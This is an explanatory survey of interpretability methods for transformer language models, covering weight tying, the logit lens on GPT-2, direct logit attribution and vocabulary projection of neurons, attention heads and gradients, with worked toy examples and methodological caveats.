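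Pappas and Henderson (2019), in *Deep Residual Output Layers for Neural Language Generation*, got more than half of this gain without raising the rank. They kept a single softmax and passed the word vectors through a small network before using them as output vectors, which brought the perplexity to 55.7. All words share this network's weights, whereas each word has its own weights in an ordinary unembedding matrix, tied or not. They conclude that a model may not need a high rank if its output vectors capture the relations between words better.

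The vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, which has mixed effects on the map. Latent semantic analysis uses a similar compression to place "physician" and "doctor" close together. But in 1,600 dimensions, at most 1,600 vectors can be at right angles to each other, so unrelated tokens also have cosines somewhat above or below zero. A small cosine is therefore poor evidence that two tokens are related.

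### Which models still tie

Among recent open models, small ones are more likely than large ones to tie their input and output matrices. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights tie them, while those with 8 billion or more do not. They also list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as untied. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied families.

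The obvious reason is the number of weights. In Pythia, a family of untied research models, the two matrices take up 73% of the weights in the version with 70 million weights and 9% in the version with 2.8 billion. Lopardo and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Hyung Won Chung and colleagues, in which untying raised a multilingual model's average score slightly, from 62.3 to 62.7. The untied model had about 50% more weights during its main training.

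### What the shared matrix learns

Lopardo and colleagues asked whether the tied matrices of transformers also resemble output matrices. They compared OLMo-1B, which is tied, with a later version that is untied. Vectors from two models are not directly comparable, because each training run arranges its dimensions differently. Without correction, the average cosine between a token's vectors in the two models was close to 0. So they first aligned the two matrices as closely as possible with a rotation, which leaves distances and angles within a matrix unchanged. They then repeated the comparison with an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew.

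| Matrices compared | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 |

The tied matrix is clearly closer to the output matrix. On average, a token in the tied matrix shares 73% of its ten nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. Comparing the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 with the 8-billion-weight one gives 71% and 37%. The result is much less clear for the tied GPT-Neo and the untied Pythia, at 41% and 37%. Pythia's two matrices share 61% of their neighbours, so the differences between the two models seem to matter more here than the difference between input and output.

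Lopardo and colleagues attribute the bias to the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the gradient on the shared matrix came from its output role during the first 1,000 steps. They then trained another copy with the gradients from the input role multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the shared matrix's cosine with the untied input matrix was 0.222, compared with 0.216 under normal training, and its cosine with the untied output matrix was 0.369, compared with 0.384.

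The direction of the change supports their explanation, but the change is tiny. If the split started at 70 to 30, multiplying the smaller part by five should have given the input role about 68% of the total, but the matrix remained much closer to the output matrix. The size of the gradients can therefore explain only a small part of the bias, unless the split changed a lot after the first 1,000 steps. There was also only one training run per setting. The intervention slightly worsened perplexity, from 35.7 to 36.6, and results on other tests were mixed.

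A matrix that suits the output may be a poor starting point for the first layers. To test this, Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens, which learns a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's hidden state. They measured, in bits, how far these predictions were from the final output, with 0 for a perfect match. At the input, the distance was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied version, and the gap between the two narrowed in later layers. For Qwen3, the distance at the input was about 25 bits for the tied model and 12 for the untied one.

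The Qwen3 figure of 25 bits is suspicious because, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a lens that gave every token the same probability would normally be off by at most 17 bits. This suggests that the lens was not fully trained, so the OLMo comparison is better evidence. Even for OLMo, Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may make up for the difference, in which case it would barely hurt the model's performance.

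### Two maps in one model

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared each token's input embedding with its output vector in several untied models and found the two largely orthogonal. Lopardo and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.012 between them for the untied OLMo-1B. These results fit Elhage and colleagues' point that unembedding is not the inverse of embedding.

A token's input and output vectors can be orthogonal even if the two matrices arrange the vocabulary similarly, because rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the angles or distances within the set. After the rotation that best aligns the two OLMo matrices, the average cosine between them rises from 0.012 to 0.440. The two matrices have 46% of a token's nearest neighbours in common. They share a good part of the vocabulary's structure, but they are far from interchangeable.

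The input matrix seems to arrange nearby tokens largely by spelling. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of words in the input matrices of six models. In DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the five tokens nearest to "run" were all the same word with different capitalisation, spacing or punctuation, rather than related words such as "running", "runner" or "ran". Shravan proposes a replacement for learned input embeddings and so has an interest in showing their weaknesses, but the pattern held across all six models. Some of these models use the same matrix for input and output, so the pattern holds for their output vectors too. Merging such duplicates before listing a token's nearest neighbours keeps them from crowding out related words.

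Cosines are also hard to compare between models. Guha calculated the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings and took the mean plus two standard deviations as a rough upper limit for unrelated tokens. The limit was 0.21 for the tied Qwen3 with 4 billion weights and 0.06 for the untied one with 8 billion, so a cosine of 0.15 would point to a real relation only in the larger model. Nearly all the models with high limits were tied, though a few tied models had low ones.

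The unembedding matrix is the natural choice for mapping how tokens behave as predictions, in both tied and untied models. In a tied model, some of its structure may come from its second role as the input matrix. Tying also affects where the logit lens starts. In GPT-2, which is tied, the first hidden state is the sum of the current token's output vector and a position vector, whereas in an untied model it is nearly at right angles to that token's output vector.

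## The logit lens on GPT-2, 2020 and 2021

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, so before the first layer the logit lens gives almost all the probability to the current input token. After the last layer, it gives the model's prediction for the next token. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the states in between, mainly in the largest GPT-2, and found that many of them also decode to sensible guesses.

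### The procedure

Researchers often study hidden states by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the state. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, point out that every layer needs its own probe and that someone has to choose the labels in advance. The logit lens needs neither training nor labels, because it reuses the model's own last step:

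1. Run GPT-2 on a text and save the hidden state after each of the 48 layers, at every position.
2. Apply the final normalisation to each saved state and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives 50,257 logits.
3. Apply the softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
4. Draw a grid with a column for each position and a row for each layer, and fill in each cell from that state's probabilities.

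For the state h(l) after layer l, the first three steps amount to

p(l) = softmax(W_U norm(h(l)))

This is GPT-2's ordinary output formula with an earlier state in place of the last one. For the 2020 plots, nostalgebraist left out the learned weights and constants of the final normalisation, which later versions of the lens normally include.

The simplest grid prints the most probable token in each cell. A second grid shows the rank of the token that the model finally chooses, so a cell with a 3 means that this token was already in third place at that layer. It tracks the model's own final choice, which may be wrong. A third grid shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions, P and Q:

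KL(P || Q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

The sum runs over all tokens, and p and q are a token's probabilities under P and Q. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and large if Q gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under P. In the third grid, P is the final distribution and Q is the distribution at the layer in question. nostalgebraist preferred this measure because it accounts for more than one token.

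### From nonsense to better guesses

The main test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which appeared after GPT-2, so the model cannot have memorised it. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Somewhat later layers tended to give words of the right part of speech or register, and the layers after those gave better guesses. In some passages, one of these stages was missing.

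After "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor", which would complete the word "autoreceptor", and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". The last example shows that the guesses approach the model's final answer even when it is wrong. In an example from Northeastern University course material, the top guess after "Miles Davis plays the" goes from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet".

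nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms a rough guess early and then refines it, and that in most cases the middle layers have already narrowed down the candidates a great deal. The post also suggests a reason for the hurry. The model has only 48 layers in which to turn the current token into a prediction of the next one, so any layers it spends holding on to the current token are lost to that task.

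The smooth approach to the final answer is weaker evidence for refinement than it looks. The state after layer 40 contains 80 of the 96 updates in the final state, so the late states must resemble the final one unless the last updates are unusually large. Sensible guesses in the first half of the model are stronger evidence, because most of the updates have not yet been added.

Ranks can also make the early layers look more predictive than they are, because the model's last step adds a fixed score to each token, whatever the text. A 2026 blog post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, applied the lens to the smallest GPT-2 with 60 prompts. The median rank of the model's final choice was between 1 and 43 at every layer tested. In GPT-2 the fixed scores come from the learned constants in the final normalisation. They correlate at 0.656 with the logarithm of the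 token's frequency, so they raise common words like "the", which are often the right answer. Without these scores, the median rank at the first layer tested worsened from 43 to 910. That is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the early states carry some information about the prediction, but much less than the rank of 43 suggests. nostalgebraist's plots left these constants out, which may be one reason why rare words like "Garland" came out on top.

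Some information appears in the lens only in late layers. In one example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence about people who use the word "plasma" for a state of matter, followed by a second sentence that broke off after "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma". Both sentences contain "when people say", so copying the word that followed it the first time would have given the answer. Yet "plasma" ranked low through most of the model and reached the top only in the last layers. In another text, which repeated itself many times, the repetition appeared in the lens only in the upper half of the model.

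### Does GPT-2 discard its input?

In the KL grid, the input state was very far from the final distribution, but the state after the first layer was already much closer, and the remaining layers changed it smoothly. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and works on predictions from then on.

A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that the plots compared everything with the output. KL divergence is not a distance, because KL(P || Q) and KL(Q || P) are generally different, so a large drop in divergence from the output doesn't tell us how far a state has moved from the input. We can illustrate this with the toy vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "the". The text is again "She went home to feed the", so the input token is "the". The final probabilities are those calculated earlier, and the other two rows are invented.

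| State | cat | dog | the | KL(final \|\| state) | KL(input \|\| state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.0 | 0 |
| After the first layer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Final | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0 | 3.9 |

The fifth column overstates how much the first layer changes the prediction. The divergence falls from 6.0 to 0.45 at that layer, but "the" is still the most probable token after it. The divergence starts high because the input state gives almost no probability to "cat" and "dog", and any state that spreads its probability more evenly avoids this penalty. In the last column, which starts from the input, the first step is much smaller, from 0 to 0.90 on the way to 3.9.

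nostalgebraist added plots of this second kind to the post, along with the rank of the input token at every layer. The jump after the input was still there, but it was far smaller. On the original plots, some values were well above 30, while no value on the new ones reached 30. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

Some tokens kept much higher ranks than others. The first "plasma" in the copying example stayed near the top, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later ones can copy them. This guess fails for "G" and "PT", the two halves of "GPT", which did not stay near the top when they first appeared. The ranks of three commas in one passage also changed in very different ways, so a token's identity can't be the only factor.

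A hidden state can retain the input token even when the lens ranks that token very low. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma", and its layers can access earlier words only through the hidden states, so some state must have kept the word in a form that the lens ranked low. Another commenter, evhub, proposed training a linear map to recover the input token from each layer's state. This would test more fairly whether the state retains the input, because such a map can use directions that hardly affect the logits.

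### Why the lens works on the middle layers

Training does not require the intermediate states to be readable through the unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist illustrates this with an imaginary model that makes the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. Each layer could undo the previous rotation before its own computation, so no information would be lost, but the lens would produce gibberish everywhere except at the end.

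The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. One is the residual stream, in which a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, while a rotation would require the layer to cancel the old vector and write a new one. The other is weight decay, a common training technique that penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours many small changes over one big change. Suppose the model has to move a hidden state by 1 unit in some direction, and the size of a layer's update is proportional to a single weight. If one layer makes the whole move with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1. If 48 layers split the move equally, each needs a weight of 1/48, and the penalty is 48 × (1/48)², or about 0.02.

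If this explanation is right, each direction should keep its meaning from layer to layer, and the states should change gradually. The plots are consistent with both predictions after the first layer. But the explanation also predicts that the states resemble the input in the early layers and slowly change until they resemble the output in the late ones. nostalgebraist had expected that pattern and could not explain the abrupt first step.

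Evidence from another model shows that the residual stream is not enough to make the lens work. A few months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had tried nearly the same technique on BERT, a model that learns to restore masked words in a sentence. They gave it sentences without masks and applied its output layer to every hidden layer. For most versions of BERT, this recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. The larger of the two standard versions did much worse than the smaller one, especially in its early layers, although both have residual connections and LayerNorm. Kao and colleagues therefore doubted that these features alone could explain the result. (The plain lens also largely fails on GPT-Neo, another model with a residual stream.)

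Experiments on BERT better support the idea that each layer changes its input only slightly. Kao and colleagues repeated some of BERT's layers without further training and found that the output layer could usually still recover the sentence. Accuracy was still about 80% when they extended ALBERT-large, a BERT variant, to 50 layers. If each layer changed its input a great deal, running it twice should have done more damage. BERT can't be used to settle whether a model retains its input, because the correct output for an unmasked word is the input token itself, whereas in GPT-2 it is the next token, which can differ from the input.

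*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of the smallest GPT-2, may explain the abrupt first step. It argues that after the first layer, the model identifies tokens mainly by what the first feed-forward part has written into the residual stream. To test this, the researchers deleted the original input embedding from the stream after that part had written its output. The average loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token, fell slightly from 3.047 to 3.044 on 3,000 web documents. Later layers therefore hardly seem to need the original embedding.

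This makes sense for a model with tied matrices. As long as a token's embedding stays in the residual stream, it raises that token's own logit, even though words rarely follow themselves. Storing the token's identity in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't decode would prevent this, and the first layer may do so. On this account, GPT-2 recodes its input rather than discarding it. But the experiment did not measure the jump in the lens's output, and it used a model with 12 layers instead of 48.

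One reader of the post had a simpler explanation. An input embedding represents only one word, while the first layer can use all the preceding text, so the prediction should improve sharply there. Context probably accounts for part of the change, but it doesn't explain why the early guesses are so often nonsense, since a guess that uses context should be more plausible than "Garland".

### The 2021 notebook

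In May 2021, nostalgebraist added an interactive notebook that readers could run themselves. It applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, including GPT-Neo and CTRL. It also separated the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts within individual layers, and tried a modified version of the last step, which, according to *interpreting GPT*, helped dramatically with some models. The step between the hidden state and the vocabulary may therefore have to vary from model to model.

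The software package *transformer-utils* reduced the procedure to a few lines of code for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. It can extract the output of any part of a model and skip everything above it, so getting the output of the sixth layer of the largest GPT-2 doesn't require computing the 42 layers above it. Newer models need adapted tools because their internal parts are organised differently. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides one for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that reads the attention and feed-forward outputs separately, as the notebook did.

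### Three ways to read the output

nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way of extracting information from a model, and expected the hidden states to contain other information that no list of token scores would reveal. The post also says that the lens shows what a layer produces but not how the layer gets there. Its guess that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space" is more ambitious, and the author labelled it as speculative.

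A lens output is easy to overinterpret. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which philosophy students tried the lens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To see whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, one student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". This could mean that the model would give "steward" a high probability if it stopped at one of those layers, that the hidden state contains a stereotype about pilots, or that later layers use the stereotype to compute the answer.

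The lens by itself shows only what GPT-2 would output if it stopped early. If we remove all layers after layer 12 and connect layer 12 directly to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, the shortened model's output is by definition the lens output. The match is exact only if the normalisation includes its learned part, so it does not quite hold for the 2020 plots. Nobody trained this shortened model, and the full model never has to produce an answer at layer 12. Saying that GPT-2 "believes" at some layer that its next word is "oreceptor" is therefore an interpretation.

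The toy model shows why we can't use the lens to determine what a state contains. If we give every vector a third coordinate, set it to 0 for all three output vectors, and again leave out the normalisation, the states (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 1) have the same logits, with "cat" first. If the next layer then subtracts the third coordinate from the first and adds it to the second, the first state doesn't change and the model still predicts "cat". The second state becomes (0, 1.5, 1), which gives "dog" a logit of 3 and "cat" only 1.5. The third coordinate therefore changes the model's prediction, although it had no effect on the logits the lens gave before that layer.

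A high rank can also mislead. It shows that the state, after normalisation, has a large dot product with a token's output vector, but some token must rank first for any state. "Steward" may rank highly because the state encodes something about women in aviation, or because it encodes jobs on aircraft in general. Distinguishing these explanations would take more prompts, such as the same list with a job that carries no stereotype.

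Finding out what later layers use requires an intervention. Lincroft and colleagues combine the lens with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In their example, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. When they copy this state into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". Later layers therefore use something in the copied state, but not necessarily the part that the lens decodes as "Paris", because the patch copies all of the state's coordinates, including those the lens can't decode.

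A model may also rely on a state less than the lens's probabilities suggest. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small transformers to start from an entity in an artificial knowledge graph and follow a chain of relations to another entity. In one of these models, the lens could read each intermediate entity at the matching position in the chain, with a peak probability of about 0.9 even for steps beyond the length of the training examples. They replaced the state at position 12 with the state from a chain with the same relations but a different starting entity. If the model took its next step from that state alone, it should have moved to the next entity in the other chain, but it did so in only 56% of cases. The model may have used other positions too, so the lens's probability of 0.9 was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that one state.

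*Copy Suppression* offers a more direct test on GPT-2 itself. It studies an attention head, one of a layer's attention units, near the end of the smallest GPT-2. When earlier layers have started to predict a word that already occurs in the text, this head often finds the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's probability. To do so, it has to detect the emerging prediction in the residual stream, which is roughly what the lens does. The researchers recomputed where the head attends using only the part of the state that lies along the word's output vector, and the head kept 25% of its effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence. This rose to 61% when they included the output vectors of closely related tokens and fitted two extra numbers for each token.

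## Reading weights and components as lists of words, from 2021

The logit lens decodes a whole hidden state, which in the largest GPT-2 is the sum of a starting vector and up to 96 updates. Each of these vectors has 1,600 numbers, like the hidden state, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix also gives a score for every token. Many of the weights inside the layers form vectors of the same size, so they can be decoded the same way. From 2021 on, researchers used this method, called vocabulary projection, to describe neurons, attention heads and training updates as ranked lists of tokens.

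### Splitting a logit into contributions

For the updates, the method is a kind of bookkeeping. The only obstacle is the final normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which we can do separately for each update, and we can move its learned weights into the unembedding matrix. That leaves the division by the standard deviation of the final state, which depends on all the updates together. If we hold this number fixed at its value in the run we are studying, the logit of a token t becomes a sum:

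logit(t) = b(t) + Σ u(t) · c / s

Here c runs over the starting vector and the 96 updates, each with its own average subtracted. u(t) is the token's output vector with the learned weights included, s is the standard deviation, and b(t) is the score the token gets regardless of the text. Researchers call splitting a score this way direct logit attribution.

Suppose the toy model has one layer, no normalisation, and the same matrix for input and output. Given the text "She went home to feed the", the model starts from the vector for "the", and the two parts of the layer add the updates in the table.

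| Component | Vector | cat | dog | the | cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | (1.5, 1) | 4.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Feed-forward | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Final state | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Attention contributes by far the most to the logit of "cat", but it contributes almost as much to "dog". The feed-forward part does more to put "cat" ahead of "dog". Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the last column is usually more informative than the logit of a single token.

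The contributions add up exactly, but we can't predict from them alone what would happen if we removed a component. Without the starting vector, the toy state would be (2, 0.5), which is about 1.8 times as long as before. A model that normalised its states to a fixed length would then shrink the other two contributions by almost half.

A component can also act through later layers. In the toy model with a third coordinate, that coordinate had no effect on the logits until the next layer used it to put "dog" ahead of "cat". Direct logit attribution would give the component that wrote the coordinate a contribution of zero and credit the next layer with the whole change, although removing the earlier component would undo it. A component with a meaningless list of tokens can therefore still be important. (The Jacobian lens of 2026, which researchers have also applied to neurons, includes the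 average effect of later layers.)

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer's layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, split them into single neurons. Each neuron has two vectors of weights, a key k and a value v, both of the same size as the hidden state. For an input x, the output is

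f = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)

The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the text so far, and the value is the vector it then adds to the residual stream. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function than max.)

The researchers studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 neurons, graduate students read the 25 pieces of training text that produced the strongest response. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

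Geva and colleagues read the values by multiplying them by the unembedding matrix. If a neuron links a pattern to its likely continuation, its value should give a high score to the token that follows the pattern. So they compared each value's top-scoring token with the token that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

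The random-token baseline is easy to beat, because a vector that always favoured a common word like "the" would also do far better. The best individual cases are more convincing. One neuron's top token was "part", and of the 50 texts that activated it most strongly, 92% continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". The near-zero rate in lower layers may mean that those neurons do something other than predict the next token, or that lower layers encode the same content in different directions (representational drift).

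We can't infer a layer's output from a single value, even a readable one. A typical text activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of their combined output was not the top token of any individual neuron.

### Themes in random lists

People often find a theme in a list of ten or thirty tokens, whether or not the model uses it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, measured how often this happens. Graduate students read the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each of 280 value vectors, from the Wikipedia model and the smallest GPT-2, and noted any pattern shared by at least four tokens. They did the same for 10 random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. The table shows the share of tokens that fitted a pattern. For real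 values and whole layer outputs, it leaves out patterns of function words or punctuation.

| Vectors | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random vectors scored about two fifths as high as the real values. This may be because related tokens have similar output vectors, so any direction that gives "dog" a high score will probably do the same for "dogs" and "Dog". A theme in a list may therefore come from the unembedding matrix rather than from the neuron. In GPT-2, patterns of meaning separated the two groups better than patterns in general, covering 24.9% of the tokens for real values and 4% for random ones. These baselines are rough because they use only 10 random vectors.

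The whole outputs of feed-forward parts did no better than random vectors by this measure. Adding up hundreds of active neurons apparently obscures their themes, so whether the lists are readable depends partly on how we divide the model.

Researchers can test a theme by intervening on the model, rather than relying on a reader to spot patterns. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at a fixed, fairly high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of continuations that an automatic classifier rated as toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%. This suggests that the hand-picked themes made a difference, though ten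 neurons chosen at random would be a cleaner comparison.

Their second application used groups of active neurons to decide when the Wikipedia model could stop before its last layer, which saved 20% of the computation and kept the final prediction in 94.1% of cases. This result is less informative about token lists, because the rule compares which neurons are active and doesn't use their tokens. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states also did about as well.

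### Attention heads, fine-tuning and singular vectors

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to keys and to attention. A key's list contains the tokens whose vectors would activate the neuron most. An attention head gives pairs of tokens instead of a list. The weights that determine what the head copies from one position to another multiply to a single square matrix M, and the score of a pair is

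score(i, j) = eᵢ M eⱼ

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the tokens' vectors in GPT-2's tied matrix. Leaving out normalisation, the score says how much the head would raise the logit of token j if it attended to a position that held token i. A similar matrix scores how strongly one token would attend to another.

With 50,257 tokens, each head has about 2.5 billion token pairs, so the top 50 are a tiny fraction. The researchers looked at heads in GPT-2 medium and found some whose top pairs concerned geography, gender or parts of words, but they chose these heads by hand. They also published keys and values with similar lists, drawn from the roughly 5% of neurons whose key and value shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. These examples show that readable weights exist, but give little idea of how common they are.

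Two of their comparisons don't depend on a reader's interpretation of the words. In the first, the top tokens of the most active weights in a layer overlapped more with the top tokens of a hidden state from that layer than with those of a randomly chosen hidden state. In the second, they tried to match the layers of two BERT models trained from different random starting points. When they projected the weights to the vocabulary, each layer tended to match the same layer in the other model, while the raw weights gave matches that looked random. The two models share a vocabulary, so projection makes their weights comparable even though their coordinates differ.

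The results on fine-tuning were less clear. Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. Words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence" came up often, but only for weights that read from the residual stream. The changes in the weights that write to it were not readable, even though the argument from addition applies most directly to those weights. This is probably because the fine-tuned model ended in a new classifier instead of the unembedding matrix, so its layers no longer had to write in the directions of output vectors.

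Another test used the vocabulary to translate hidden states from one GPT-2 model for use in the fine-tuned layers of another. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy in classifying film reviews, where guessing gives 50%. The other eight did not clearly beat guessing.

Beren Millidge and Sid Black argued in 2022 that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, because most neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 give lists that mix unrelated topics. They instead applied singular value decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into terms ordered by strength. Each term reads one direction and writes another. In one attention head in layer 22, they found a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. By their own judgement, about 70% to 80% of the 50 strongest directions in the later layers had a clear theme, while none did in random matrices.

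Removing the "fire" direction made GPT-2 give "fire" a lower probability in a sentence where that word was expected. But removing a direction from one place rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, perhaps because other layers have similar effects. Also, if two terms in the singular value decomposition have nearly equal strength, a small change in the weights can mix their directions, so the themes of those directions may be partly accidental.

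### Poland, Warsaw and Beijing

Vector arithmetic like that relating "king" to "queen" also appears inside language models. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and used the logit lens to track its answer across layers. "Poland" ranked first after layer 18, and the feed-forward update in layer 19 changed the top-ranked word to "Warsaw".

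They saved this update and used it in a context unrelated to capitals, a repeating list of the words "table mug free China" that broke off before "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all countries, the right capital came first in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. Similar vectors put a capitalised word first in 53.5% of cases and a past tense in 7.8%. The method worked only for one-to-one relations, and the model seemed to use this mechanism only when it had to recall the answer from training, not when it could copy it from the prompt.

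Direct logit attribution suggests that the saved vector adds the same scores to the vocabulary whatever the country is, apart from the effects of normalisation and the remaining attention parts. The vector can raise capitals above countries, but it can't contain the information that Beijing belongs to China and Vienna to Austria. The hidden state for "China" must already favour "Beijing" over other capitals, which fits Beijing's rank of about 10th before the intervention. It also fits one of the errors Merullo and colleagues report, in which the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

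A hidden state encodes much that is irrelevant to such a step. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) points out that the state for "boat" may also encode its first letter, its rhymes and its lack of capitals. According to that paper, the arithmetic works well only after a projection onto the part of the state that encodes meaning. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), linear regressions predicted the states of the answers from those of the questions and separators with an R² (the share of variation explained) near 1. When the researchers shuffled the answers, the R² fell to nearly 0, which rules out that the regressions would fit any set of answers equally well.

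### Gradients as lists of words

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, took the gradients computed during training and projected them onto the vocabulary. A gradient matrix has millions of entries, but it is enough to read a few vectors, because for a prompt of n tokens the matrix is a sum of n outer products. Each product combines a vector from the forward pass with an error vector passed back from the output.

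We can calculate the error vector at the top by hand. To make a token more probable, training pushes the hidden state towards that token's output vector and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the correct word in the toy example is "dog", the push is (1, 2) − (1.57, 1.35) = (−0.57, 0.65). Its dot products are 0.72 with "dog", 0.57 with "the" and −0.50 with "cat". "Dog" correctly comes first, but "the" is a close second only because its vector points away from "cat". Even in this small example, the second-ranked word is unrelated to what the model is learning.

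The residual stream carries this vector back to every layer. Katz and colleagues computed the gradient that would make the smallest GPT-2 complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". "Paris" topped the word list in most layers, and related words such as "Macron" appeared in others. This result follows partly from the method, because the error vector starts out dominated by the target's output vector. The lists in the lower layers were harder to explain.

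An editing experiment is a better test of whether the description is useful. The researchers edited one feed-forward part without using the gradient. They added the target's output vector to it, scaled by how strongly each neuron responded to the prompt. On 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as the leading methods. It did worse than one of them, ROME, at changing the answer to reworded prompts and at leaving other facts unchanged.

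### The practice in 2025 and 2026

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats vocabulary projection as a standard tool whose main limitation is the assumption that inner layers share the output's vector space. Researchers now use it to label sparse autoencoder features as well as neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of learned vectors, using only a few at a time. Each learned vector is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix gives a list of tokens. A list of dishes and ingredients, for example, suggests the label "food". The label describes the tokens the feature promotes directly, and may miss both the texts that activate the feature and its effects through later layers.

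Training such autoencoders takes a lot of compute, and some researchers have gone back to the model's own weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for using neurons. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and feed-forward parts into singular directions with separate functions, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes singular vectors as an alternative that needs no extra training.

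Interpretations of token lists can still claim more than the evidence supports. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) projected the first principal component at each layer of several models. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the early lists had no clear meaning and the late ones contained words of doubt and regret, which the paper links to the model's confidence. But in a Mistral model, the middle list was about family relations, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

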